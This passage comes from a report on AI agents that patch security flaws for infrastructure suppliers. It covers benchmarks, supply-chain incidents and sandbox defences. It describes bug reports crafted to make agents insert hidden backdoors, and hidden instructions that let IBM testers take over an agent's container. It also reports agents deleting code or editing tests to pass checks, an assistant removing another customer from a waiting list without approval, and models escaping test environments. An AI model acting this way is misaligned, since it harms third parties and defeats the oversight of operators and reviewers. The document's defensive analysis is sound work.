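| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

If Codex tried to repair 1,000 flaws like these, 592 patches would pass every check. Another 155 would stop the original attack but not all the similar ones, and 225 would stop all the attacks but fail a check on normal behaviour. The remaining 28 would not stop even the original attack. A supplier that tested patches only by replaying the original attack would accept 972 of them, including 380 that fail the other checks.

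Patches broke functionality much more often than they introduced memory errors. On average, 95.7 percent of patches passed the check for new memory errors on harmless inputs, but only 75.5 percent produced the right output and 79.9 percent passed the project's tests. The memory check would not detect a patch that weakened a password rule, so these figures provide little evidence about other kinds of new flaws.

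PatchBench is deliberately hard, so 59 percent is probably too low for flaws in general. In the pumping-station program, the missing check belongs beside the copy operation that crashes. In *EviRepair*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that every system they tested did well on one common type of overflow, for which the crash report usually points to the right place. Their own system, which has separate agents gather and review evidence before patching, passed up to 96.33 percent of SEC-bench. The doubts about SEC-bench apply to that score, but the system also passed the hidden tests for up to 89.13 percent of a different set of 230 flaws.

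On the other hand, PatchBench's checks missed some bad patches. The researchers read the Codex patches that had passed and found that 7.1 percent only partly fixed the cause of the vulnerability. Raising the budget to $25 per task increased Codex's score only to 61.5 percent, and there were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra were not in the test and may do better.

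Team Atlanta's Atlantis did best of the three systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in PatchBench, but general-purpose coding agents using the same models beat it. Shen and colleagues partly blame its fixed procedures, which its designers had built around weaker models. They also cite an earlier study on the contest's tasks, in which 16 to 38 percent of the patches from Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code passed all the automatic tests but were wrong.

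### Attacking the patch before release

A supplier can find more of these mistakes by having a second agent attack each patch. In the system that Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) built for *P2PATCH*, one agent writes a working attack from a description of the flaw, and another patches the program. The attacking agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw. If it succeeds, the patching agent must stop that attack too, and the cycle continues for up to four rounds.

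Tests of the system covered 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had stopped its first attack. That count may overstate the number of different attacks, because the software checked that each attack worked but not that it used a new idea.

To score the final patches, the researchers wrote 324 further attacks that the agents never saw. The developers' official patches stop all of them. An agent that wrote one patch and finished stopped an average of 78.1 percent of the attacks on each flaw. Attacking each patch during the repair raised this average to 84.7 percent. A patch that stops four of five attacks scores 80 percent, even though an attacker needs only the fifth, so the number of flaws for which a patch stops every attack is more useful to a supplier.

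| What the researchers counted | One patch, no attacks on it | Patch attacked and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of unseen attacks stopped per flaw | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Share of all 324 unseen attacks stopped | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| Flaws with every unseen attack stopped | 65 of 101 | 76 of 101 |
| The same result scaled to 1,000 flaws | 644 | 752 |

Of 1,000 flaws, about 248 would stay open, not the 153 a reader would expect from taking 84.7 percent as the share of flaws closed. The system would produce no acceptable patch for about 30 of these, and its patches for the other 218 would fail against at least one of the researchers' attacks. Some of the 752 successful patches might also fail against an attack the researchers didn't think of, since they wrote only one for some flaws.

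The extra work is cheap, raising the average cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09, which works out to about $15 for each additional flaw whose patch withstood every attack. The main results come from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. With GLM 5.2, a stronger model, the patches stopped an average of 92.1 percent of attacks.

Agents should not be held to a standard that people also fail to meet. For 40 of the 101 flaws, the researchers found attacks that still worked after the developers' official patch. One of the flaws was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An attacker could name a file so that the library wrote it outside the intended folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's location began with the folder's name, but if the folder was called "target", a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" also passed. They did not correct the check for more than nine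 years. Attacking the agent's patches raised the average share of attacks they stopped, among those the official patches had missed, from 42.1 to 62.5 percent.

### Agents that go beyond the task

In PatchBench, Buttercup (another of the DARPA contest systems) had to repair an overflow in nDPI, a tool that identifies network traffic. It stopped the crash by deleting the entire block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections, which removed the feature instead of fixing it.

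An agent can take the same kind of shortcut in a live system. In August 2026, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system so that its user could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, adds that the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. The agency classes this as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. The case involved a consumer assistant, so it doesn't show how often patching agents do this, but it does show that an agent can damage somebody else's records without an attacker.

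A patching agent whose goal is to pass a test could change the test instead of fixing the code. Iranmanesh and colleagues guarded against this with a separate program that runs the attacks and determines whether they succeed. It also restores any attack files that the patching agent alters and undoes any changes that the attacking agent makes to the product's code. A supplier could similarly keep its tests where the agent can run them but not edit them.

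Human review was still needed despite these safeguards. Two people checked each finished patch for unintended changes, weakened security and tampering with tests. They rejected one patch by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 by GPT-5.6 Luna, all of which had passed the automatic checks. A supplier that switched to a cheaper model and dropped the review could therefore release many more bad patches.

### Bug reports that corrupt the patch

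An attacker may be able to corrupt a patch without access to the code. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, added false technical details to genuine bug reports for Python projects. These details made it seem that a proper repair needed an extra piece of code. That code let an attacker run commands, but only when the program received a particular value. The patch fixed the real bug, and it passed the ordinary tests because they never supplied that value.

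For the supplier of the pumping-station program, such a report might describe a real crash and then ask for a small "diagnostic helper" as part of the fix. An agent that followed the report would add the helper.

Chen and colleagues tested three agents with five models from 2024 and 2025. They assumed that the project either merged any patch that passed its tests or had a careless reviewer. Up to 91 percent of correct patches were also vulnerable. That rate came from an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11 percent of the test's 300 bugs, so about 30 patches were both correct and vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4, in a different agent, had a rate of 87 percent but fixed 45 percent of the bugs, producing about 117 such patches. A more capable model can thus give an attacker more usable patches even if a smaller share of its correct patches is vulnerable.

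The researchers could not exploit all of these weaknesses. They counted a patch as vulnerable if a scanning tool flagged the added code and other parts of the program called that code. When they tried to trigger the weakness, they succeeded with 10 to 73 percent of the correct patches, depending on the agent and model. The true share may be higher because they tried only a limited set of inputs.

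In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with 750 misleading reports based on 150 real Python bugs. They wrote the reports to get the models to introduce five kinds of weakness, including hidden commands and poor protection of sensitive data. With GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R, an average of 51.7 percent of the reports led to a patch that passed the tests but contained the weakness.

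The drop from 91 to 51.7 percent doesn't mean that newer models are safer, because Chen and colleagues counted only correct patches, while Trad and colleagues counted every attempt, including those that failed to fix the bug. Among patches that passed the tests, the newer models' rates are about 74 to 83 percent. The newer models did resist the older reports much better, with attack success rates of 18.8 to 26.4 percent, though Trad and colleagues had to reconstruct most of those reports. As with hijacking, a model that resists older attacks may still be vulnerable to newer ones.

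Trad and colleagues kept only new reports that had already misled another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made these reports more likely to succeed. They also tested Claude Opus 4.5, but only on 206 reports that had worked on all three main models. It was misled in 85.4 percent of cases. That result shows a stronger model can be vulnerable, but it isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary attack would succeed.

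Automatic checks caught too few of the bad patches. Traditional code-scanning tools classified 39.4 percent of the cases correctly on average. AI models given the bug report, the patch and the scanner's findings got 65.9 percent right. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 75.8 percent right, compared with 98.1 percent on the older reports. Neither study measured how well an experienced engineer would do, which matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all expect a person to approve patches.

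Both studies also used agents that repair ordinary bugs at an outsider's request. An agent that patches only the flaws it finds itself gives an attacker fewer chances to suggest what the repair should contain, though it still reads the project's files. Suppliers can't ignore outside reports, since customers and researchers find real flaws. But suppliers could give the agent only the input that causes the crash and leave out the reporter's explanation and suggested fix. That would remove the text that carried the attack in these experiments, along with some information useful to the agent.

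### What the tests leave out for control software

All of these studies used ordinary open-source software, and the agents had its complete source code and a working way to build it. Software in a controller, a signalling system or a medical device often has to meet conditions that the tests did not measure.

A patched program can produce the right output but run too slowly. A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs its program in a repeating cycle. Suppose each cycle must finish within 10 milliseconds and normally takes 9.7. If a patch adds a message check that takes half a millisecond, the controller will miss its deadline and may shut down. PatchBench would not detect this because it compares programs' outputs, not their speed.

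The right response to a bad message also depends on the equipment. In PatchBench, a patch can stop an attack by making the program reject the input. A web server may be able to reject a request safely by ending the process that received it, but a controller that did the same could leave a cooling pump without instructions. The controller has to discard the message and keep running, or put the equipment into a safe state, which differs from plant to plant. A test suite that covers only the software may not check for that state.

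A patch that works on an agent's modern test machine may behave differently in an older device because of the compiler, which turns source code into the instructions that a processor runs. The supplier of a 15-year-old controller may still need the compiler it used when the product was certified. Two compilers can produce different instructions from the same source, and some even remove a safety check that they treat as unnecessary. The supplier therefore has to test the version it will release.

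Sometimes there is no source code, perhaps because the supplier has gone out of business. An agent would then have to work out what the compiled program does, change its machine instructions and fit the new ones into whatever memory is free. PatchBench's 59 percent figure can't be used to predict how well agents would do this.

Hospitals may provide some of the missing evidence. The US health research agency ARPA-H is funding a programme called UPGRADE to find and repair flaws in medical devices. ARPA-H says health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale. *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* announces ten teams, an initial commitment of up to $43 million and the goal of securing equipment in days instead of months. Trail of Bits plans to use AI to produce several alternative repairs for each flaw and test them. Red Balloon Security is working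 on the unusual formats in which manufacturers package device software.

The programme's central idea is to test changes on a digital replica before they reach a patient. In Healthcare Brew's *A pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024), the programme's manager described the replica as a kind of "gym" for trying out changes to a hospital's network. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026) describes one team's share of the funding, up to $7 million for a system that would deliver security updates autonomously. Both sources describe plans and contain no results. To show whether the patches are correct, a trial would need to report how many of them changed a device's timing or alarms, as well as how many flaws they closed.

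### Proof as a stronger test

Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs a program might receive. A ten-byte message can take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different forms, and a computer trying a billion per second would need 38 million years to test them all. Formal verification can cover every input with a mathematical proof. Someone states exactly what the program must do or avoid, writes a proof that it always complies, and has a computer check every step.

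Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs that made the property false. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

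The project turned existing fuzz tests into statements to prove. Each test exercises one entry point of a library, and Claude had to prove that no input to it could cause a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project found and repaired hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files.

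EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the compiled test program for each entry point finishes normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The size limit would hardly matter for a PLC, whose messages are far shorter. The more important limits are that the proofs apply only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They also don't cover parts of a library that the entry point never reaches, or show that an alarm arrives on time.

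A proof like this would be a very good way to detect patches that stop only the known attack. If a second type of message could still overflow the memory in the pumping-station program, and the entry point accepted that type, the proof would fail. But the proof would not detect most broken functions. A program that rejected every message would be useless, but Claude could still prove it free of crashes because it would never overflow. The hidden commands in the corrupted patches could also go undetected, because a program can run an attacker's command without crashing.

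Catching those problems requires a specification, a fuller description of what the program should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its data format. That proof goes much further than showing that the code won't crash, but it was possible because a precise standard already existed. A water utility may have no equally exact description of how its pumps should behave. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system.

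Formal verification can miss mistakes in the formal model or in whatever the proof leaves out. Researchers who used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, found a bug in the formal description of the RISC-V processor. The proofs for lean-zip, a compression program, covered compression and decompression but not the code that reads an archive's header, and a 156-byte file could crash the program. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the method but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system formally verified.

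Proofs about compiled code are particularly useful for control software because they cover the instructions that the device will run. They don't depend on an old compiler being correct, and in principle they don't require the original source. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor than RISC-V. A controller with its own processor and operating system would need its own model. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that older programming languages may lack the formal definitions and tools needed for proofs that start from source code.

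Galois, which specialises in formal verification and leads one of the UPGRADE teams, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that if AI can automate proofs, suppliers could eventually prove that certain flaws are absent instead of finding and patching them one by one. That is plausible for code that reads messages and files, where memory errors are common and "never crash" is an easy requirement to state. For the logic that runs a plant, engineers would first have to write down requirements such as "the relief valve opens within 200 milliseconds of a high-pressure signal". The patching agent should not be able to change those requirements, because proving that a patch meets the wrong requirements would not protect the plant.

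## What would a compromised tool do to power, transport, health and industry?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced an infrastructure failure to a compromised AI patching agent. The closest evidence comes from break-ins at the makers of other security products, harmful updates from trusted suppliers, and a few attacks that disrupted physical equipment. This evidence suggests that a compromised agent could leak secrets fairly easily and might stop services at many sites. Destroying a transformer or making two trains collide would be much harder, because other equipment and people could prevent it.

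There are four kinds of harm to consider:

- An attacker steals the agent's list of unpatched flaws, or the passwords and tokens within its reach.
- An attacker uses the agent to put harmful code into one system, such as a supplier's test server.
- A supplier sends a harmful or faulty update to all its customers.
- The agent becomes unavailable after suppliers or operators have come to depend on it.

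Stealing data is easier than sending out a harmful update, because stolen data doesn't have to pass a review or a test. A faulty update can also do damage without any attacker.

### Stolen credentials and unpatched flaws

The best comparison for a hijacked security tool is Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security. Trivy checks software for security problems but is not an AI agent. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build their code.

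One of Trivy's automated jobs on GitHub had access to secrets and could run code that outsiders submitted. The security company Snyk dates this mistake to October 2025 and notes that another firm's tool flagged it in November. On 28 February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw exploited it to steal an access token that at least 33 automated jobs at Aqua used.

Aqua Security (2026) disclosed the break-in on 1 March, but the attacker came back. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that the Trivy team replaced its credentials over a few days and did not revoke all the old ones at once. The attacker may have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

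On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-33634*, the attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, so even projects that had deliberately stayed on an old version could receive the malicious code. The malicious release was available for about three hours and the altered component for about 12 hours. GitLab's *Embedded Malicious Code in Trivy binary* (2026) describes how the code searched memory and files for login keys and cloud passwords, then sent them to a web address that resembled Aqua's.

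NHS Digital advised British health organisations to treat any build process that had run the affected versions as fully compromised and to reset all its secrets. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) found that a small number of the foundation's projects used the Trivy component. The harm in these accounts is the actual or possible theft of credentials, not the failure of a physical service.

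A compromised patching agent could give an attacker more than Trivy did, because it may run in the same build process with a token that can change the product's code, and it may know about unrepaired flaws. An agent that works on an isolated copy with only test accounts would give an attacker much less. A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the Trivy attack, because the attacker replaced the tool itself.

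The nearest precedent for the theft of details about unpatched flaws is the breach of F5, whose equipment manages network traffic for large organisations. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025) records that a state-backed attacker kept long-term access to F5's network and took source code and details of undisclosed flaws in its BIG-IP products. CISA ordered US federal agencies to deal with the risk.

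The F5 attacker obtained details of flaws in one company's products. An AI company that scans code for many suppliers may hold details of flaws in all of their products, and Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws, could become a similar target. By Anthropic's own count, 4,458 of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers still had no patch in early November. Many of those may be minor or mistaken, but the full list would still save an attacker a lot of searching. Stolen details of a flaw in a plant's PLC could remain useful until the next yearly outage.

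### Updates that customers trusted

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is the standard example of a harmful update from a trusted supplier. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the company's build system. When a build of Orion started, their malware replaced one source file with a malicious version, then restored the original afterwards.

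SolarWinds then signed the finished program and released it as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the first malicious release went undetected for almost nine months. The attackers broke further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, mainly to spy on them, but they could have used the same access to do something more destructive.

An attacker who hijacked a patching agent would normally be in a weaker position than the SolarWinds attackers, who changed the code after the developers had finished with it, so reviewers could not see the change. The agent submits its changes as pull requests, which an engineer can read and reject. But the engineer may miss a malicious change, because the agent also supplies a plausible reason for it and may have altered many other files that week. If the agent can reach the build server, an attacker who hijacks the agent has much the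 same opportunity as the SolarWinds attackers had.

Attackers have also used a trusted update to destroy data. In 2017, the NotPetya malware reached its first victims through a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread by itself. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, puts the damage at more than $10 billion and says the attack halted the shipping company Maersk for a week. The malware stopped Maersk by wiping the office computers that track containers, and did not need to reach a ship's engine or a crane.

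On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs in the core of Windows and watches for attacks. The update, a new configuration file, made Falcon look for a 21st value when the program supplied only 20. Falcon then read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows.

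CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to restart many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found disrupted services at 759 (34 percent) of the 2,232 US hospitals they could check. In England, many family doctors could not open their patients' records.

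An agent's patch to a supplier's product usually goes through the supplier's tests and then waits for the operator to install it. The CrowdStrike Falcon file was riskier because it went straight to running computers. The closest equivalent for a patching agent would be a virtual patch at the firewall, where a mistake could spread just as fast.

### Losing the tool

In October 2022, a Danish software supplier called Supeo shut down its servers after a cyberattack. This disabled an app that train drivers at DSB, Denmark's state railway, used to look up speed limits and track works. They could not drive safely without it, so DSB's trains stood still for several hours, even though the attacker had not needed to tamper with the trains or signals.

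Losing a patching agent would rarely disrupt pumps or trains immediately, because they don't need one to run. The damage would build up slowly. Suppose a supplier's agent checks 50 reported flaws a week and its engineers can check ten without it. If a break-in forces the supplier to switch the agent off for four weeks, 160 reports go unchecked. Losing the agent could be serious if the intruder has also stolen its findings, since the supplier would have to repair those flaws urgently without its usual tool.

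The effect would be quicker if an agent also managed an operator's firewall rules. The operator would then have to keep the old rules, which might not block new attacks, or find someone who still knew how to write them.

### The outages of November 2026

Some officials think the rush to repair flaws is already disrupting services. From 12 to 17 November 2026, separate faults hit US air traffic control, Microsoft 365 and several banks. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials blamed routine maintenance and patching, not cyberattacks. In *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch software, but the research chief of Downdetector, which collects outage reports, said the cluster was partly a coincidence and that outages were falling overall.

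The details fit Warner's explanation only loosely. The worst disruption began on the afternoon of 13 November, when a telecommunications failure destabilised 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft on long routes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports about 12,462 cancellations that day, although the halt did not cause all of them. The FAA's early findings pointed to two sites. At one of them, a contractor was installing a new router, which was an equipment upgrade rather than a security patch.

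Microsoft 365 failed for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's preliminary review found a defect that had been in its gateway software since July. The defect caused no trouble until another problem sent extra traffic to a gateway already short of capacity. A supplier that tests an AI-written patch for a week could miss a defect like this.

Neither explanation involves an AI agent. Arun Sundararajan of New York University suggests in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that better AI scanning may still have contributed to the outages by creating more patches to install. He argues that finding flaws has improved much faster than fixing them. His colleague Vasant Dhar objects that nobody has fully explained the outages. The evidence so far suggests that hurried changes to old systems are risky, but it doesn't show that AI-written patches are unsafe.

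Congress returned to the subject on 2 December, in a hearing largely about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Leiserson testified about three recent cyber incidents and one outage as examples of the problems facing cybersecurity (*Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, 2026). *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a series of such hacks over six months by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others.

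The most prominent incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which a Senate hearing had already examined in September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). It matters for patching agents because the models broke into another company's systems without an attacker telling them to. But the models were not patching software, and no power, transport or health service failed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, told the December hearing that such incidents "trace back to human decisions", including who issued the credentials.

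A failure could have happened without becoming public. In *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, White reports Leiserson's warning that gaps in US reporting rules may keep regulators from learning of incidents at private companies. An operator that did report a failure might not know an agent had caused it.

### From a bad patch to a blackout

An attack through a supplier's patching agent would begin in much the same way in every sector. There is evidence for most of the steps, but nobody has shown all of them working together.

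| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Text in a library or bug report steers the agent | Tested, by AI Now and others |
| The bad patch passes automatic tests | Tested, with misleading bug reports for Python projects |
| The patch also gets past the supplier's engineers and product tests | Inferred |
| A signed update carries harmful code to customers | Documented at SolarWinds, without an AI agent |
| The attacker uses the code to disturb a service | Depends on the sector |

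In the power sector, the supplier might make the program that control rooms use to open and close circuit breakers, the large switches that connect power lines. The bad patch adds a hidden command, and a grid company installs the update. The attacker still needs a route to the control room, which a firewall should block, and must know which breakers supply which districts. Opening enough breakers at once would cause a blackout.

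Protective relays would not prevent a blackout. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a breaker when it detects a fault. Disconnecting equipment this way can save a transformer from burning out, but it doesn't keep the power on. The power company would have to send crews to close the breakers by hand.

In December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power by hand within about six hours. BlueDot estimates that the attackers spent more than six months inside the network preparing for a strike that lasted 30 minutes. They had to learn how each company's controls worked. A compromised patching agent at a supplier could give an attacker the source code of those controls, but not a plan of the local grid. So although a blackout like this one is realistic,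 the route to it through an agent is inferred.

Lasting damage would be harder to cause because the attacker would also have to disable the relays. Modern relays are small computers that receive updates too. If a bad patch made a relay ignore a dangerous current, the grid company might not notice until the next lightning strike. The company can reduce this risk by testing each relay with simulated faults after an update and by using backup relays from a different manufacturer.

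### Trains and hospitals

Railways have a strong defence in the interlocking, a system that blocks routes on which two trains could meet. If an agent's bad patch crashed the program that dispatchers use to request routes, trains would soon have to stop because nobody could set new ones. If the patch instead let an attacker request conflicting routes, the interlocking should block them. The likely result is therefore a day of cancelled trains, as in Denmark.

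To cause a collision, the attacker would have to change the interlocking itself and get the change past the independent safety assessor. Staff could also make a dangerous mistake while moving trains by hand signals and telephone. The path from a patching agent to stopped trains is an inference, and the path to a collision is more speculative. Air traffic control can also respond safely to a failure by keeping aircraft on the ground, as the FAA did in November.

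A hospital cannot keep its patients safe by shutting down. In a hypothetical case, an agent patches a flaw in the software that sends blood test results to the wards. The patch rejects any message above a certain length, which fixes the flaw but also discards results with long comments from the laboratory. A doctor who doesn't see a dangerous potassium level may treat the patient too late. This harm can occur without an attacker if a patch breaks a function, as many patches did in the strictest tests.

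A hospital laboratory can prevent harm by telephoning urgent results, and wards can fall back on paper forms. These procedures work well for a few hours but are slow. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals, delayed blood tests for months. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed.

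The clinical effect of losing a laboratory system is therefore documented, but the idea that a patching agent could cause such a loss is an inference. BlueDot also cites a patient who died after ransomware forced a German hospital to turn emergency patients away, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay had caused the death.

### Industrial plants

In a chemical plant, an attacker might target the firmware of a programmable logic controller that controls the pressure in a tank. The attacker steers the manufacturer's agent into adding a weakness, and the plant installs the new firmware at its yearly outage. The attacker then needs a route into the control network and has to know which valve to close. Even then, the plant's separate safety controller should shut the process down before the tank bursts.

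Forescout permanently disabled a WAGO controller in a test. A malicious update that did the same could leave a plant waiting for replacement hardware. The test covered only part of this path, on one device, so the route through a patching agent and the effect on a whole plant are inferences.

Defeating the safety controller, a plant's last automatic protection, is difficult even for well-resourced attackers. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The operation lasted two years, according to BlueDot. A key switch on the controllers could have blocked the attackers' code, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. When the attackers loaded their code, the controllers' processors detected a mismatch, and the plant shut down safely, without an explosion.

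A compromised patching agent at the safety controller's manufacturer could have saved those attackers some work. They had to study the device from the outside, whereas the agent would have had the device's source code and perhaps a list of its flaws. Access to the agent would not have revealed how that plant's pipes and tanks behaved. Such an agent might also weaken the separation between the PLC and the safety controller. If one company makes both and patches them with the same agent, a single compromise could affect the process and its protection together.

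### The same risk at one site or at 200

Even if sharing one agent does not change the average number of failures, it could cause utilities and hospitals to all fail on the same day, leaving them unable to help one another.

Suppose that 200 utilities use patching agents, and that each agent has a 0.5 percent chance per year of a compromise that stops service at every utility it covers. In one case, all 200 utilities share a single agent. In the other, each has its own, and the compromises are independent. In both cases, an average of 200 × 0.005 = 1 utility per year loses service.

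| | One shared agent | 200 independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites that fail per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 99.5% | 36.7% |
| Chance that more than ten sites fail in a year | 0.5% | About 1 in 125 million |
| Chance that all 200 fail in the same year | 0.5% | About 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰ |

Utilities that share an agent go many years without a failure, which may make the agent look safer than it is. Over 20 years, there is a 9.5 percent chance of at least one year in which all 200 utilities fail. With independent agents, at least one utility fails in almost two years out of three, but the others can nearly always help.

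The averages are equal only if every failure does the same damage. Suppose a utility recovers in one day when neighbours can help and in five days when they can't. Independent agents then cause about one day of lost service per year across the group, while the shared agent causes 0.005 × 200 × 5 = 5 days. The shared agent would have to be five times harder to compromise to match them. It could be, because a large AI company can afford better security than a small utility, but an agent with access to 200 utilities is also a more attractive target.

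Using several suppliers limits the size of a disaster but doesn't make failures rarer. With ten independent agents that cover 20 utilities each, the chance that at least one group fails in a year rises to 4.9 percent, but the failure would probably affect 20 sites instead of 200. Shared weaknesses reduce this benefit. If half of each agent's risk comes from a weakness in an AI model they all use, the chance that all 200 utilities fail together is still about 0.25 percent.

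The damage also depends on how quickly operators install updates. Imagine 200 plants that each install the latest update once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year. If a supplier discovers and withdraws a harmful update within 12 hours, as with the altered Trivy component, an average of about 0.3 plants install it (200 × 0.5 / 365). If the update goes unnoticed for nine months, roughly as long as the SolarWinds attack did, about 150 plants install it. One advantage of slow patching is therefore that other customers may discover a bad update first.

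## Do isolation, limited access and human approval contain the risk?

Together, isolation, limited access and human approval can keep a hijacked agent away from a plant and limit what an attacker steals. They are less reliable at stopping a bad patch that looks like a good one, because catching it depends on tests and human review, which both miss a lot.

### A sandbox without network access or secrets

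A sandbox is the main defence against hostile code like that in the Friendly Fire experiment. The code would still run, but on a machine that the supplier deletes afterwards. If that machine holds no passwords and has no internet connection, the attacker can steal little more than the code under review and has few ways to send it out.

An isolated agent still needs one connection, to its model, unless the model runs on the same machine. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude models reviewed patches in containers whose only route out was a gateway to the model. The models could still read files, run commands and write their own tests, and a review by Opus 5.5 cost about nine cents on average. This shows that an agent can do useful work in isolation, but nobody attacked the containers to test whether they would hold. An attacker might try to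 smuggle data out through the gateway or in the text of a proposed patch.

Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because each new ability needs configuring and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Building a program often involves downloading other software, so the supplier has to collect that software beforehand. A supplier of industrial equipment may also have to connect a real controller to the sandbox, preferably a spare that the supplier can wipe.

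Some sandboxes isolate very little. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that IBM Research ran in 2025 on companies' own agent products. One product, similar to a patching agent, read bug reports on GitHub, located the faulty code and proposed repairs.

The researchers hid instructions in a bug report so that the agent would read them but a person viewing the page would not. The agent could run only commands that matched an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs, and the researchers used them to take over the container. From there they could connect to an outside server and reach stored copies of other repositories. The company's monitoring did not flag the activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

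The second product let customers build their own agents. Its container also allowed unrestricted outbound connections, and it kept data from earlier sessions that another user might have been able to read.

Eykholt and colleagues blame too much reliance on user review and pattern matching. The first product's developers had argued that users who tag a bug report for the agent "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but those users could not consent to instructions they couldn't see. The tests covered only two products, both poorly isolated, so they provide little evidence of how a well-built sandbox would perform. They show that an attacker can still get through when a company has a container, an approved list and a human in the process.

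### What the US agencies changed after the summer's escapes

In October 2026, US agencies published guidance on securing the environments where companies train and test their most capable agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance followed break-ins that summer by AI models that had got out of their test environments. Security experts said those environments had lacked basic technical limits and outside monitoring.

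NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices. The agencies recommend single-use machines, and network access only to approved destinations through a monitored gateway. They also tell companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Sandboxes for scanning and patching agents therefore have to be stronger than those for ordinary malware, which usually tries a few known tricks, because these agents are good at finding new flaws, including in their own sandboxes.

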